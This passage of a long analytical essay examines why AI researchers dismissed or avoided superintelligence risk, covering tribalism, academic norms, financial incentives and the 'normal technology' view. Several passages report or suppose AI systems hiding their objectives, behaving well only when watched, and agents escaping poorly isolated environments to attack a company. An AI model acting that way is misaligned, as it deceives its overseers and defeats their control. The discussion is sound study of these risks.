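Other items on the list concern the people giving the warning. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared them to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms, and said that fearful minds fill in what they do not know. Russell points out that Turing, Wiener, Good and Marvin Minsky, who can hardly be called unqualified, all raised concerns, and that nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control fission. Etzioni also complained that gloomy predictions leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors,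 and Mark Zuckerberg said that anyone arguing against AI is arguing against safer cars. Russell thinks this has the logic backwards, because if AI had no benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no danger, and if people mishandle the danger, they will lose the benefits. Between 1991 and 2010, for example, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate of the years just before Chernobyl.

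The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious risk. Russell replies that such a culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail. This is Russell's best argument for the cultural explanation, because Pinker was relying on people to point out risks while objecting when they did so about AI.

Russell's diagnosis is tribalism, an instinct to "circle the wagons" when people seem to be attacking AI. This fits the charges of Luddism and neglected benefits fairly well, since both amount to calling a safety warning disloyal. It fits LeCun and Ng less well, and Etzioni is also a complicated case. Yampolskiy (2021) notes in *AI Risk Skepticism* that Etzioni was an early leader in AI safety who co-wrote a 1994 paper subtitled "a Call to Arms", with a title taken from Asimov's First Law of Robotics. Etzioni had thought about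 how to stop machines from harming people and still found the fear of superintelligence silly.

A joke by Alexander that Russell quotes in his book gives some support to Russell's diagnosis. The sceptics, Alexander wrote, think a couple of bright people should start work on the problem but nobody should panic or try to ban AI research. The believers think nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, but a couple of bright people should start work on the problem. If the two camps wanted the same thing, they were arguing mostly about tone and allegiance. The joke no longer fits the believers as a group, because many of them have since signed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

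### The AI100 statement

Russell used tribalism to explain one sentence from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-term project based at Stanford University. Seventeen researchers, including Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wrote its first report. According to AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), a "race of superhuman robots" is not coming any time soon and is probably not even possible.

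To Russell's knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compares the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He found no argument or evidence for it in the report, and he wonders what could show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

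In context, the sentence is milder than Russell makes it sound. It comes just after a complaint about frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels, and it begins "Unlike in the movies". The panel was considering life in a typical North American city about fifteen years ahead. The sentence also refers to a race of robots, which is not the same as a superintelligence, and Russell's paraphrase drops the word "probably".

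But even the milder reading is evidence about the culture, because the panel was still responding to Hollywood in 2016, two years after Bostrom's book. An earlier panel had done much the same in 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and AI100 grew out of that panel's meeting. Yampolskiy quotes its conclusion, which was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" and of any large-scale loss of control. The 2009 panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. If researchers encounter an idea mainly as a public misconception to correct, they have little reason to look for the strongest case for it.

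### What the norms do to individual researchers

Critch's list of biases shows how a norm can affect what a paper includes. The prospective co-author who wanted it cut thought academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. Critch took it out, but the co-author then decided not to appear on the paper anyway. Critch later thought he should probably have put the passage back. He recalls that getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk was "like pulling teeth", because they were afraid of looking weird. The struggle was a major reason he cut his academic post to about one day a week in 2022.

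The co-author's stated reason was unrelated to looking weird. An editor might give the same reason for cutting a detour into psychology from any computer science paper, and only Critch's account is public. Still, at the co-author's request, a paper written for AI researchers left out this evidence because they did not know it, so they remained unaware of it.

People can also censor themselves when nobody has asked them to. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on a forum where many people take the risk seriously, recalled answering a survey of safety researchers in August 2020. The commenter gave honest probabilities but worried about making the community "seem a bit weird", even though the survey was probably anonymous. After two conversations, the commenter also noticed that they had given oddly low forecasts for advanced AI. This is one person's recollection,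 but if such self-censorship is common, researchers' public statements will understate their private beliefs.

Sometimes the pressure is direct. Yampolskiy reports that after he and a co-author published a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them, worried that the paper could harm the field's development and funding. He also lists "Keep it quiet" as an objection made by people who fear that talk of danger will bring regulation or another "AI winter", a period when funding dries up, which some researchers had already lived through after earlier hype failed.

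The demand for present-day evidence is harder to separate from good science. Krueger notes that no safe experiment could settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes many machine learning researchers as having a "conservative epistemology", meaning that they doubt abstract arguments can establish strong conclusions without directly relevant data. The opinion piece *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced* goes much further and calls the claim that advanced AI will inevitably cause extinction "fundamentally inexpressible" in academia, because nobody can reduce it to a benchmark.

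Academic norms allow work on the control problem when someone finds a formal version of it. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, contains no prediction of doom, and a reviewer could check every step. The drawback is that researchers will tend to study the parts of the problem that fit into a paper, and a claim like MIRI's prediction of extinction does not fit.

Specialisation can keep researchers from engaging with the question even when they are not hostile to it. By about 2016, Krueger found that strangers at conferences had become polite. He would tell them that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and that they worked on computer vision. When he asked whether they worried about it, they said not really, because they mostly thought about their own area. He felt they were treating him like a member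 of a cult whose beliefs they did not want to hear. But they might equally have been behaving as specialists usually do, since someone who works on computer vision also has little to say about database security. Yampolskiy makes the related point that knowing everything about cement does not make someone an expert on where to put a building's emergency exits.

Labels make this worse because they mark anyone who makes a claim as a member of a group. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may keep quiet to avoid being grouped with the "doomers". Yampolskiy lists dozens of terms critics have used, including "technopanic", "pseudoscientific", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". The essay *AI Risks* (2023) quotes the historian David C. Brock, who calls such fears "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

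Krueger, on the other side, has written that experts who knowingly play down the danger are "traitors to humanity". *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who said that researchers and institutions censor themselves or fall into denial because the risks are unsettling, and one who attributed talk of existential risk to male status anxiety. Each of these speakers was explaining why opponents hold their views instead of responding to their arguments. Six people saying that self-censorship happens is also weak evidence of how common it is.

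### Scepticism as a kind of science denial

Yampolskiy made the most systematic attempt to classify the sceptics. He describes several kinds of people. Some have no training in AI safety, and some are experts in a different part of AI. Others are professional sceptics, such as the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, who doubt strange claims as a matter of course. Some have not read the literature or have met only its weaker arguments, and some have a conflict of interest. He then sorts the objections themselves into six groups:

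| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off; something else is more important |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; we can always turn it off |
| AI safety | Nobody can do useful safety work yet; AI can never be made safe |
| Ethical | A superintelligence would be kind; the smarter beings should win |
| Biased | Most AI researchers are not worried; safety work slows research down |
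| Miscellaneous | Ordinary research will solve the problem; regulation will prevent it |

*Yampolskiy's groups of objections to AI risk, with some of his examples.*

The list shows how little the sceptics have in common. Some think superintelligence is impossible, while others would welcome it as humanity's successor. A single cultural norm is unlikely to have produced both views.

Yampolskiy compares such scepticism to climate change denial and to the tobacco companies' assurances that cigarettes were safe. He defines AI risk denial as denial or unwarranted doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and says he adapted the wording from descriptions of other science denial. The comparison depends on there being a consensus, which he finds in open letters and "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it". But people mostly join the AI safety community because they already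 think the risk is serious. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists, who did not have to believe in global warming to enter their field. In the same paper, he says that AI safety grew up outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. He also dismisses the objection that most researchers are not worried, because voting doesn't settle facts. That is fair, but it applies equally to his own appeal to consensus.

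The evidence for risk from superintelligence is also weaker than the evidence on climate change or smoking. Climate scientists have temperature records, and epidemiologists could count smokers with lung cancer, but nobody can yet test a superintelligent system. Yampolskiy accepts this, so he reserves "pure denialism" for people who deny the risks of existing AI systems and counts doubt about superintelligence as scepticism. He also discloses that, as a safety researcher, he would gain if the field grew, and he suggests that scientists from other disciplines should act as an impartial jury. Elsewhere he is less careful, writing that a sharp mind can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced, which doesn't account for a critic like Thorstad.

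Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make the assumption more openly in a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They sort the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and so treat every argument as a mistake from the start. They criticise the view of Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who thought there was a 90% chance of things going well by default. That leaves a 10% chance of things going badly, which most people would call alarming. Because the survey groups Shah, who was working on the problem, with people who think the danger is zero, its classification does little to explain why researchers avoid the subject.

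### What the norms protect

These habits developed because leading figures in the early decades of AI wrongly predicted that machines would soon match people, not because researchers wanted to avoid thinking about extinction. Yampolskiy grants that the sceptics who doubted those predictions improved the research that followed. Researchers who forgot this history would be more likely to believe unfounded claims.

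The case for caution is even stronger where little can be tested. *No, AI probably won't kill us all*, an article in The Conversation, points out that people do not agree on what intelligence is, let alone what superintelligence would involve. Researchers therefore have to rely on speculation and philosophical argument as much as on evidence and proof. Someone who insists on data in such a field will avoid accepting many false claims, though they will also miss some true ones.

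Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, applied this standard to surveys. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to answer a survey that asked, among other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. He read the questions and declined because many of them came from what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective. He thinks that merely asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. His refusal was principled, but a survey will underrepresent sceptical views if sceptics decline to take part.

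Some people who work on AI safety also want to keep the field separate from existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that tying the two together may exclude researchers who approach safety differently, and may turn people who doubt the extreme scenarios against safety measures in general. Its survey of mostly peer-reviewed research found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as inputs designed to fool a model. On this account, part of the resistance comes from how people worried about existential risk present the subject.

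Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gives an example of the norm both working and failing. When OpenAI built the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini recalls going on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 harmed nobody, so he was right, but his scepticism gave him no way to tell when caution would become reasonable. He now thinks that he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to do harm, and that the people warning about later models had the better argument.

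Whether that is a serious flaw depends on how much warning people will get. Brooks, as quoted in *AI Risks*, thinks existential dangers will not be sudden and that there will be time to change course. If so, researchers can wait for evidence and lose little. If a solution takes decades, as in Russell's asteroid example, waiting for data could be disastrous for this question even if it is sound for almost every other question in computer science.

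### How the norms have shifted

The mockery had begun to fade before 2023. Krueger dates the change to around 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared and a top machine learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. By then Bengio had moved from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing.

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes Bengio's "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the winter and much of a spring he spent adjusting. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio admits that he had paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He writes that for most of his career, his results seemed very far from human abilities and the work was purely academic. He also asks how rational colleagues with the same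 humanist values can disagree so strongly, and calls for more humility.

This fits poorly with the cultural explanation. If disapproval had been the main obstacle, Bengio should have changed his mind when respected people spoke up. Russell did so in 2013, and Bengio's own student argued with him by email for days. His views shifted somewhat, but only a new machine changed his mind about the urgency. Carlini's reasons also depend on what models can do. Both seem to have waited for evidence and then accepted it, though Bengio's remark about attention suggests that the culture had made the evidence easier to miss.

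Others saw the same machines and heard the same colleagues but were not persuaded. In his 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng compared the fear of AI to earlier panics that elevators would cause "brain fever" and that cars would destroy the world. He acknowledged that the latest wave was more intense and had the support of prominent scientists. His public disagreement with them suggests that the field had not simply replaced one compulsory opinion with another.

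Since then, the subject has appeared in venues where it would once have been out of place. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, a mainstream journal, published the paper by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues on the kind of survey that Dietterich refused to answer. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) is an extended version of Carlini's keynote at the Conference on Language Models, in which he asked language model researchers whether the technology justified its present and possible future harms.

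In December 2025, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that researchers were talking too much about extinction in her keynote at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" According to Futurism, when an audience member objected that people already knew about immediate harms such as chatbot addiction, she said she did not see those discussions and kept hearing about "mass unemployment versus human extinction". Ten years earlier, Krueger could barely get strangers at conferences to stay on the subject. Tufekci's complaint is only one speaker's impression, not a count of papers, but few people would have thought to make it in 2015.

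The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) describes people who had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Krueger still meets some open hostility. He thinks the usual dismissal used to be "too far off" and is now "AI is all hype", along with the charge that companies promote fears of extinction as a scam. He answers that AI safety research is older than Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

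In September, a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, set off an online panic. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people discovered that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction, and that some put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. The stigma that Krueger met in 2013 seems to have mostly faded, at least among leading researchers, though a doctoral student whose supervisor dismisses the risk as hype may still find it wiser to avoid the subject.

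## The view that money, careers and competition reward looking away

A doctoral student who avoids the subject to please a supervisor is protecting a career. An engineer at an AI company may have shares worth millions of dollars to protect as well. Yampolskiy thinks such people can hardly judge their own products impartially, since their reputation, funding and stock options depend on AI developing unhindered. He cites the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that a man struggles to understand something if his salary depends on not understanding it.

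If nobody can control a superintelligence with anything like present methods, developers would have to stop or slow down, and they would lose income, status and their lead over competitors. They therefore have a reason to hope that warnings about the control problem are false. If hopes affect how people weigh evidence, developers will find more faults in these warnings than a disinterested reader would. A company that slows down alone will also lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, so even a director who cares little about money has a reason to hope that no slowdown is needed.

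### How a stake can affect judgement

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. A person can do this without lying or even noticing. For example, an engineer might read ten papers arguing that her company's models are dangerous and ten equally good papers arguing that they are safe. Each time she checks a paper, she has a 30% chance of finding a flaw that seems serious enough to dismiss it. If she checks each reassuring paper once and each alarming paper three times, she accepts about seven of the reassuring papers but only three or four of the alarming ones (10 × 0.7³ ≈ 3.4). She can defend every rejection, even though she stopped looking for flaws sooner when she liked the conclusion.

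Economists and psychologists have produced a similar bias in the laboratory. In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of students negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a road accident, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. Both read about the same case, but their predictions of the award and their judgements of a fair settlement tended to favour their own side. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) recounts that the larger this bias was, the less likely the two were to settle. Deadlock was also more common when students knew their role. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment on computers and got largely the same results. The experimenters assigned these students a side, whereas an engineer has chosen hers and may have spent years on it.

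People also avoid information that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* describes the standard experiment, in which a participant can take $5 and give a stranger $5, or take $6 and leave the stranger $1. In another version, she sees only her own payment unless she clicks a button, at no cost, to find out what the stranger would get. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* reports a replication in which about two-thirds of participants chose not to find out, and selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points.

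An AI researcher who never reads the case for instrumental convergence may be doing the same thing, and Krueger found that most of his colleagues had not thought hard about where AI leads. But *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* found that people can have other reasons for staying ignorant. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* also looked for the effect in a game about bribery and did not find it.

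None of these experiments put the participants in danger. A superintelligence that escaped control might kill the engineer along with everyone else, but looking away is still in her interest if her own choices barely change the risk. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks that resigning would lower it by one part in a million. If she resigned, she would lose her whole salary and be almost no safer. She can therefore see the danger clearly and still keep working out of self-interest. Money can explain why people who believe in the danger don't act on it, but it can explain disbelief only if people also adjust their beliefs to fit their jobs.

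### Doubt as a political tool

In a 2018 paper, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, considered whether companies might promote scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims. His main precedent was the "tobacco strategy", which began in the 1950s, when cigarette companies told officials and the public that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, so governments should not regulate it. The strategy only required the science to seem unsettled, and other industries later used it on acid rain and global warming.

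Baum thought the strategy could work even better for superintelligence. Many of the relevant experts build the technology themselves, as if tobacco agronomists had been the ones studying lung cancer. Doubt was already common among academics with no industry ties, so a company would not need to pay anyone to invent it. The doubt would also be hard to dispel, because superintelligence does not exist and so cannot be tested. Some of the companies that might build it, such as Facebook and Google, also control much of what people read.

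Baum also described motives that have little to do with company profits. One is the fear of another AI winter, like the one in which a British research council sharply cut its support for AI after a critical report in 1973. Yampolskiy quotes Baum's suggestion that superintelligence also threatens people's self-worth, because it is hard to feel good about your abilities if a computer will soon surpass them. This would affect even a tenured professor who owns no shares.

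In 2018, all this was mostly conjecture. Baum found no advertising campaigns by sceptics and little abuse. Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had both played down the danger. One observer thought Zuckerberg was protecting Facebook's business, but Baum acknowledged that this might be only a guess. He cited a survey of 45 projects to build AI with general, human-like abilities, only two of which dismissed the risks. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

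For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts on X attacking people who warn about AI. The attacks rose sharply after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September. Many came from accounts tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups that the industry supports. In the same period, President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

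Johnston is an advocate for AI safety. He found the accounts by searching for the attacks, so his sample can't show how much of the public's scepticism comes from the industry. Some of the most active accounts had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who dismiss the fears as industry hype. Many of the posts had little to do with evidence about AI. They called safety advocates a "doomer cult" or linked them to the "woke left", whereas the tobacco companies claimed to be arguing about science.

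The comparison with tobacco is damning mainly because some companies knew the truth of what they publicly disputed. Baum's example is ExxonMobil, whose scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company ran publicity campaigns casting doubt on it. Johnston has good evidence that people with money at stake have pushed against regulation, but he offers no document showing that an investor privately accepted the danger while denying it in public, so the investors may believe what they say.

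### Company heads who warn about their own products

If a stake in AI produces disbelief in its dangers, founders should be the most sceptical, followed by employees with shares, and people with no connection to the industry should worry most. Surveys that compare company researchers with academics test this better than a few famous names do, but the company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are a problem for the theory. One of them, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic and has more to lose from a halt than almost anyone. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

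Yann LeCun looks like a better fit for this explanation. He now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. But he argued against these fears years ago, when he worked for Facebook, so the new company can't be the reason for his view.

A more careful version of the theory is that self-interest affects what people conclude from the risk. The head of an AI company would find it hard to enjoy the job while believing that nobody should build superintelligence, but can believe that it is so dangerous that careful people should build it first. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour says of such people that "the risk is the justification".

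An episode from OpenAI's early years shows how money and competition might draw attention away from the danger. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) repeats a *New Yorker* account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise the company on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI could help avert a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. He recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Brockman may remember it differently, but in Hedley's account the subject changed without anyone having to deny the danger.

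Almost any statement fits the more careful version. If a founder who denies the risk and a founder who announces it are both serving their interests, their statements can't be used to test the theory, though their conduct might be.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

Some critics say the opposite, that companies profit from talk of doom. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) recorded this charge, aimed mainly at Elon Musk, who warned about AI while developing it. It became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

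The simplest version of this argument is that warning about AI's dangers makes it look powerful. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), the technology critic Paris Marx argues that predictions of disaster get companies into the news and impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that customers will assume an AI able to wipe out civilisation can also handle some work emails. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, writes that perhaps the usual business measures don't matter if a company is building humanity's last invention. He thinks the appeal of this idea to investors helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI.

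A possible example is Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic launched in 2026. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a critical article on a Chinese business site, Anthropic announced that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, gave the price at which 12 organisations could use its model. This looks like a sales pitch, though a company that sincerely thought its model was dangerous might also restrict it to a few customers, and would still have to charge them.

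O'Sullivan's larger claim is that the builders of AI gain authority as humanity's "reluctant guardians" by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand. He argues that this role suits them because it requires huge investment, little regulation and control in few hands. The science writer Philip Ball thinks journalists have helped. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that they assumed Coxon must know best because he had worked on the technology, and hardly asked where his claims came from. Ball thinks the industry has so successfully promoted the myth of super-smart men whose machines nobody else can understand that it now seems to believe it.

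These critics also think that talk of extinction hides harms that AI is already causing. O'Sullivan describes Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices dictate their movements, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who are traumatised by viewing the worst material online. People could address these harms now through unions and ordinary laws, but he thinks such remedies seem quaint next to the threat of extinction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the same complaint about the harms of data centres and AI used in war.

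Critics can call the warnings advertising without accusing anyone of lying. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon believes what he says, and Serazio writes that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. That makes the charge more plausible and may explain some of the reluctance to engage. When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics hear either hypocrisy or what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls "fear-based marketing". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that safety researchers are sincere but finds their calm hard to believe. He thinks most people who saw a 10% chance of extinction next year would be out of their minds with fear, not making charts about it.

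### What the companies have done

Alexander's best evidence against the charge is that Amodei took part in a debate about how to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. Alexander also points out that Hinton, Bengio and others with nothing to sell are just as worried. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, so he gains nothing if the company's value rises.

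These dates support Krueger's reply that the companies did not invent the warning, which O'Sullivan and Ball don't dispute. But a belief Amodei held sincerely in 2013 could still be good for business in 2026.

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If talk of extinction helps to sell shares, a prospectus is where one would expect to find it. The company also disclosed that its models are increasingly doing its safety research, that they have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

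The length means little, because Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words. Companies also list risks so that investors can't later sue them for keeping quiet. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes extinction from AI seriously, read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as routine and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If he is right, Anthropic said less about existential risk when it was asking investors for money, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. The theory's defenders could reply that lawyers write prospectuses, and that the advertising had already happened in the press.

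The idea that talk of doom keeps regulation away fits poorly with O'Sullivan's own examples. He notes that a US executive order put its most forceful obligations on the largest and most capable models, and made their developers share technical information with the government. The order fits better with a rival theory, which Alexander calls the most popular, that large companies want rules so strict that smaller competitors can't survive them. The companies' lobbying is better evidence on whether that theory is right than their statements about extinction.

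Anthropic has held to some of its principles when doing so hurt it. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal is hard to explain as marketing, but it did not concern superintelligence. On the control problem, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its core business plan is to build AI that improves itself. Coxon resigned because he thought the companies were racing towards self-improving AI.

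O'Sullivan sees the same priorities at work at OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". But the board had complained about honesty, not extinction, so an employee could support Altman without thinking that she was choosing profit over survival. The episode is better evidence that a board has little power when the staff and the main investor oppose it.

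Overall, the companies' conduct is consistent with that of people who believe in the danger and do what they can about it without falling behind competitors. Self-interest explains the limits of their actions much better than it explains their beliefs.

### Interests among those who warn

People who warn about AI can have financial motives too. In an essay for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), its co-founder Marc Andreessen compares them to the supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s. Some were "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining society, and others were "bootleggers", who made money when it was illegal. He suggests that some apparent Baptists are really bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so his argument about financial motives applies at least as well to him.

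O'Sullivan, who has no such investments to defend, also thinks money has helped the warnings spread. Philanthropists linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, have paid for much research on AI safety, and he argues that money and prestige draw young researchers to superintelligence and away from present harms. Johnston agrees that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the warnings. According to Huxiu, the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements calling for regulation, while an opposing group paid online creators $5,000 for each optimistic post. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to tell her viewers that AI would soon destroy humanity, and had scripted how frightened she should look. She refused, and the firm would not reveal who was paying.

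A researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous might check reassuring papers more carefully than alarming ones. Developers have far more money, with $141 billion raised by Anthropic alone, but that makes little difference to her judgement, which depends on what she herself stands to lose. But many safety researchers could earn more at an AI company, so money is a poor explanation of why they began to worry, though someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around the danger may find it hard to stop.

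## The view that the reluctance is reasonable

Many people who set the control problem aside know the arguments well and have no AI shares to protect. They think the case for alarm has gaps, and that it is reasonable to spend time on other things until somebody fills them. Some of their reasons are weaker now because AI systems did things in 2026 that prominent sceptics had not expected, but those results barely affect their other reasons.

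### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the most developed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. The word "normal" confused some readers, so in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they explain that they did not mean to understate the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

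One argument for this view is that most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, which spreads slowly even if a laboratory can improve a model overnight. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. If AI enters important work as slowly as electricity entered factories, people will have decades to find such mistakes.

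Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather stop a capable system from gaining power than try to give it the right goals. Researchers usually focus on goals because they worry that such a system will gain power and then use it against people. A company can log everything an AI assistant does, cut it off automatically if it behaves oddly, and let it read invoices but not move money. These precautions work even if nobody knows the assistant's goals.

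Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, because people use tools. They think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, where chance limits accuracy, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. MIRI disagrees, pointing out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that games reward speed, which matters little in most work. But they accept that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's moves. If more jobs turn out to be like chess, people working with AI will not have much control.

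Narayanan and Kapoor are least convincing on deception. They say a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal, but its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This holds for a machine that misbehaves openly, but not for one that behaves well because it is being watched. They call deception an engineering problem and note that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. They may be right, but Anthropic has since told investors that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, so detection has to improve faster than concealment.

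The argument also assumes that organisations give AI systems freedom only after the systems have proved reliable. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, says OpenAI did otherwise because it wanted a good score on a hacking test. He says it gave AI agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and released the agents into poorly isolated environments, which led to a series of attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A leading company had skipped the cautious steps that Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take, although no superintelligence was involved.

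Their essay also leaves out military AI, which they say needs deeper analysis. This is a large gap, since an army at war may have strong reasons to hand over decisions quickly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects more generally that a technology can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it.

### Whether anyone can build a superintelligence

Newport wrote his essay in September 2026, a day after several Anthropic employees said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine, or whether it is possible, and that bigger language models will not be enough. In his view, the companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will work out the missing steps and program better versions of themselves. He calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

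The idea that AI could improve AI is old, but it is no longer only a story, because AI systems are already helping to make better ones, though how much they help is uncertain. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's statement in May that its Claude model had written 80% of the code the company merged. He also describes a November assessment by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio is suspicious of the assessment because Anthropic commissioned it, removed the most useful evidence from the public version and was about to sell shares. METR itself stressed how uncertain its estimate was.

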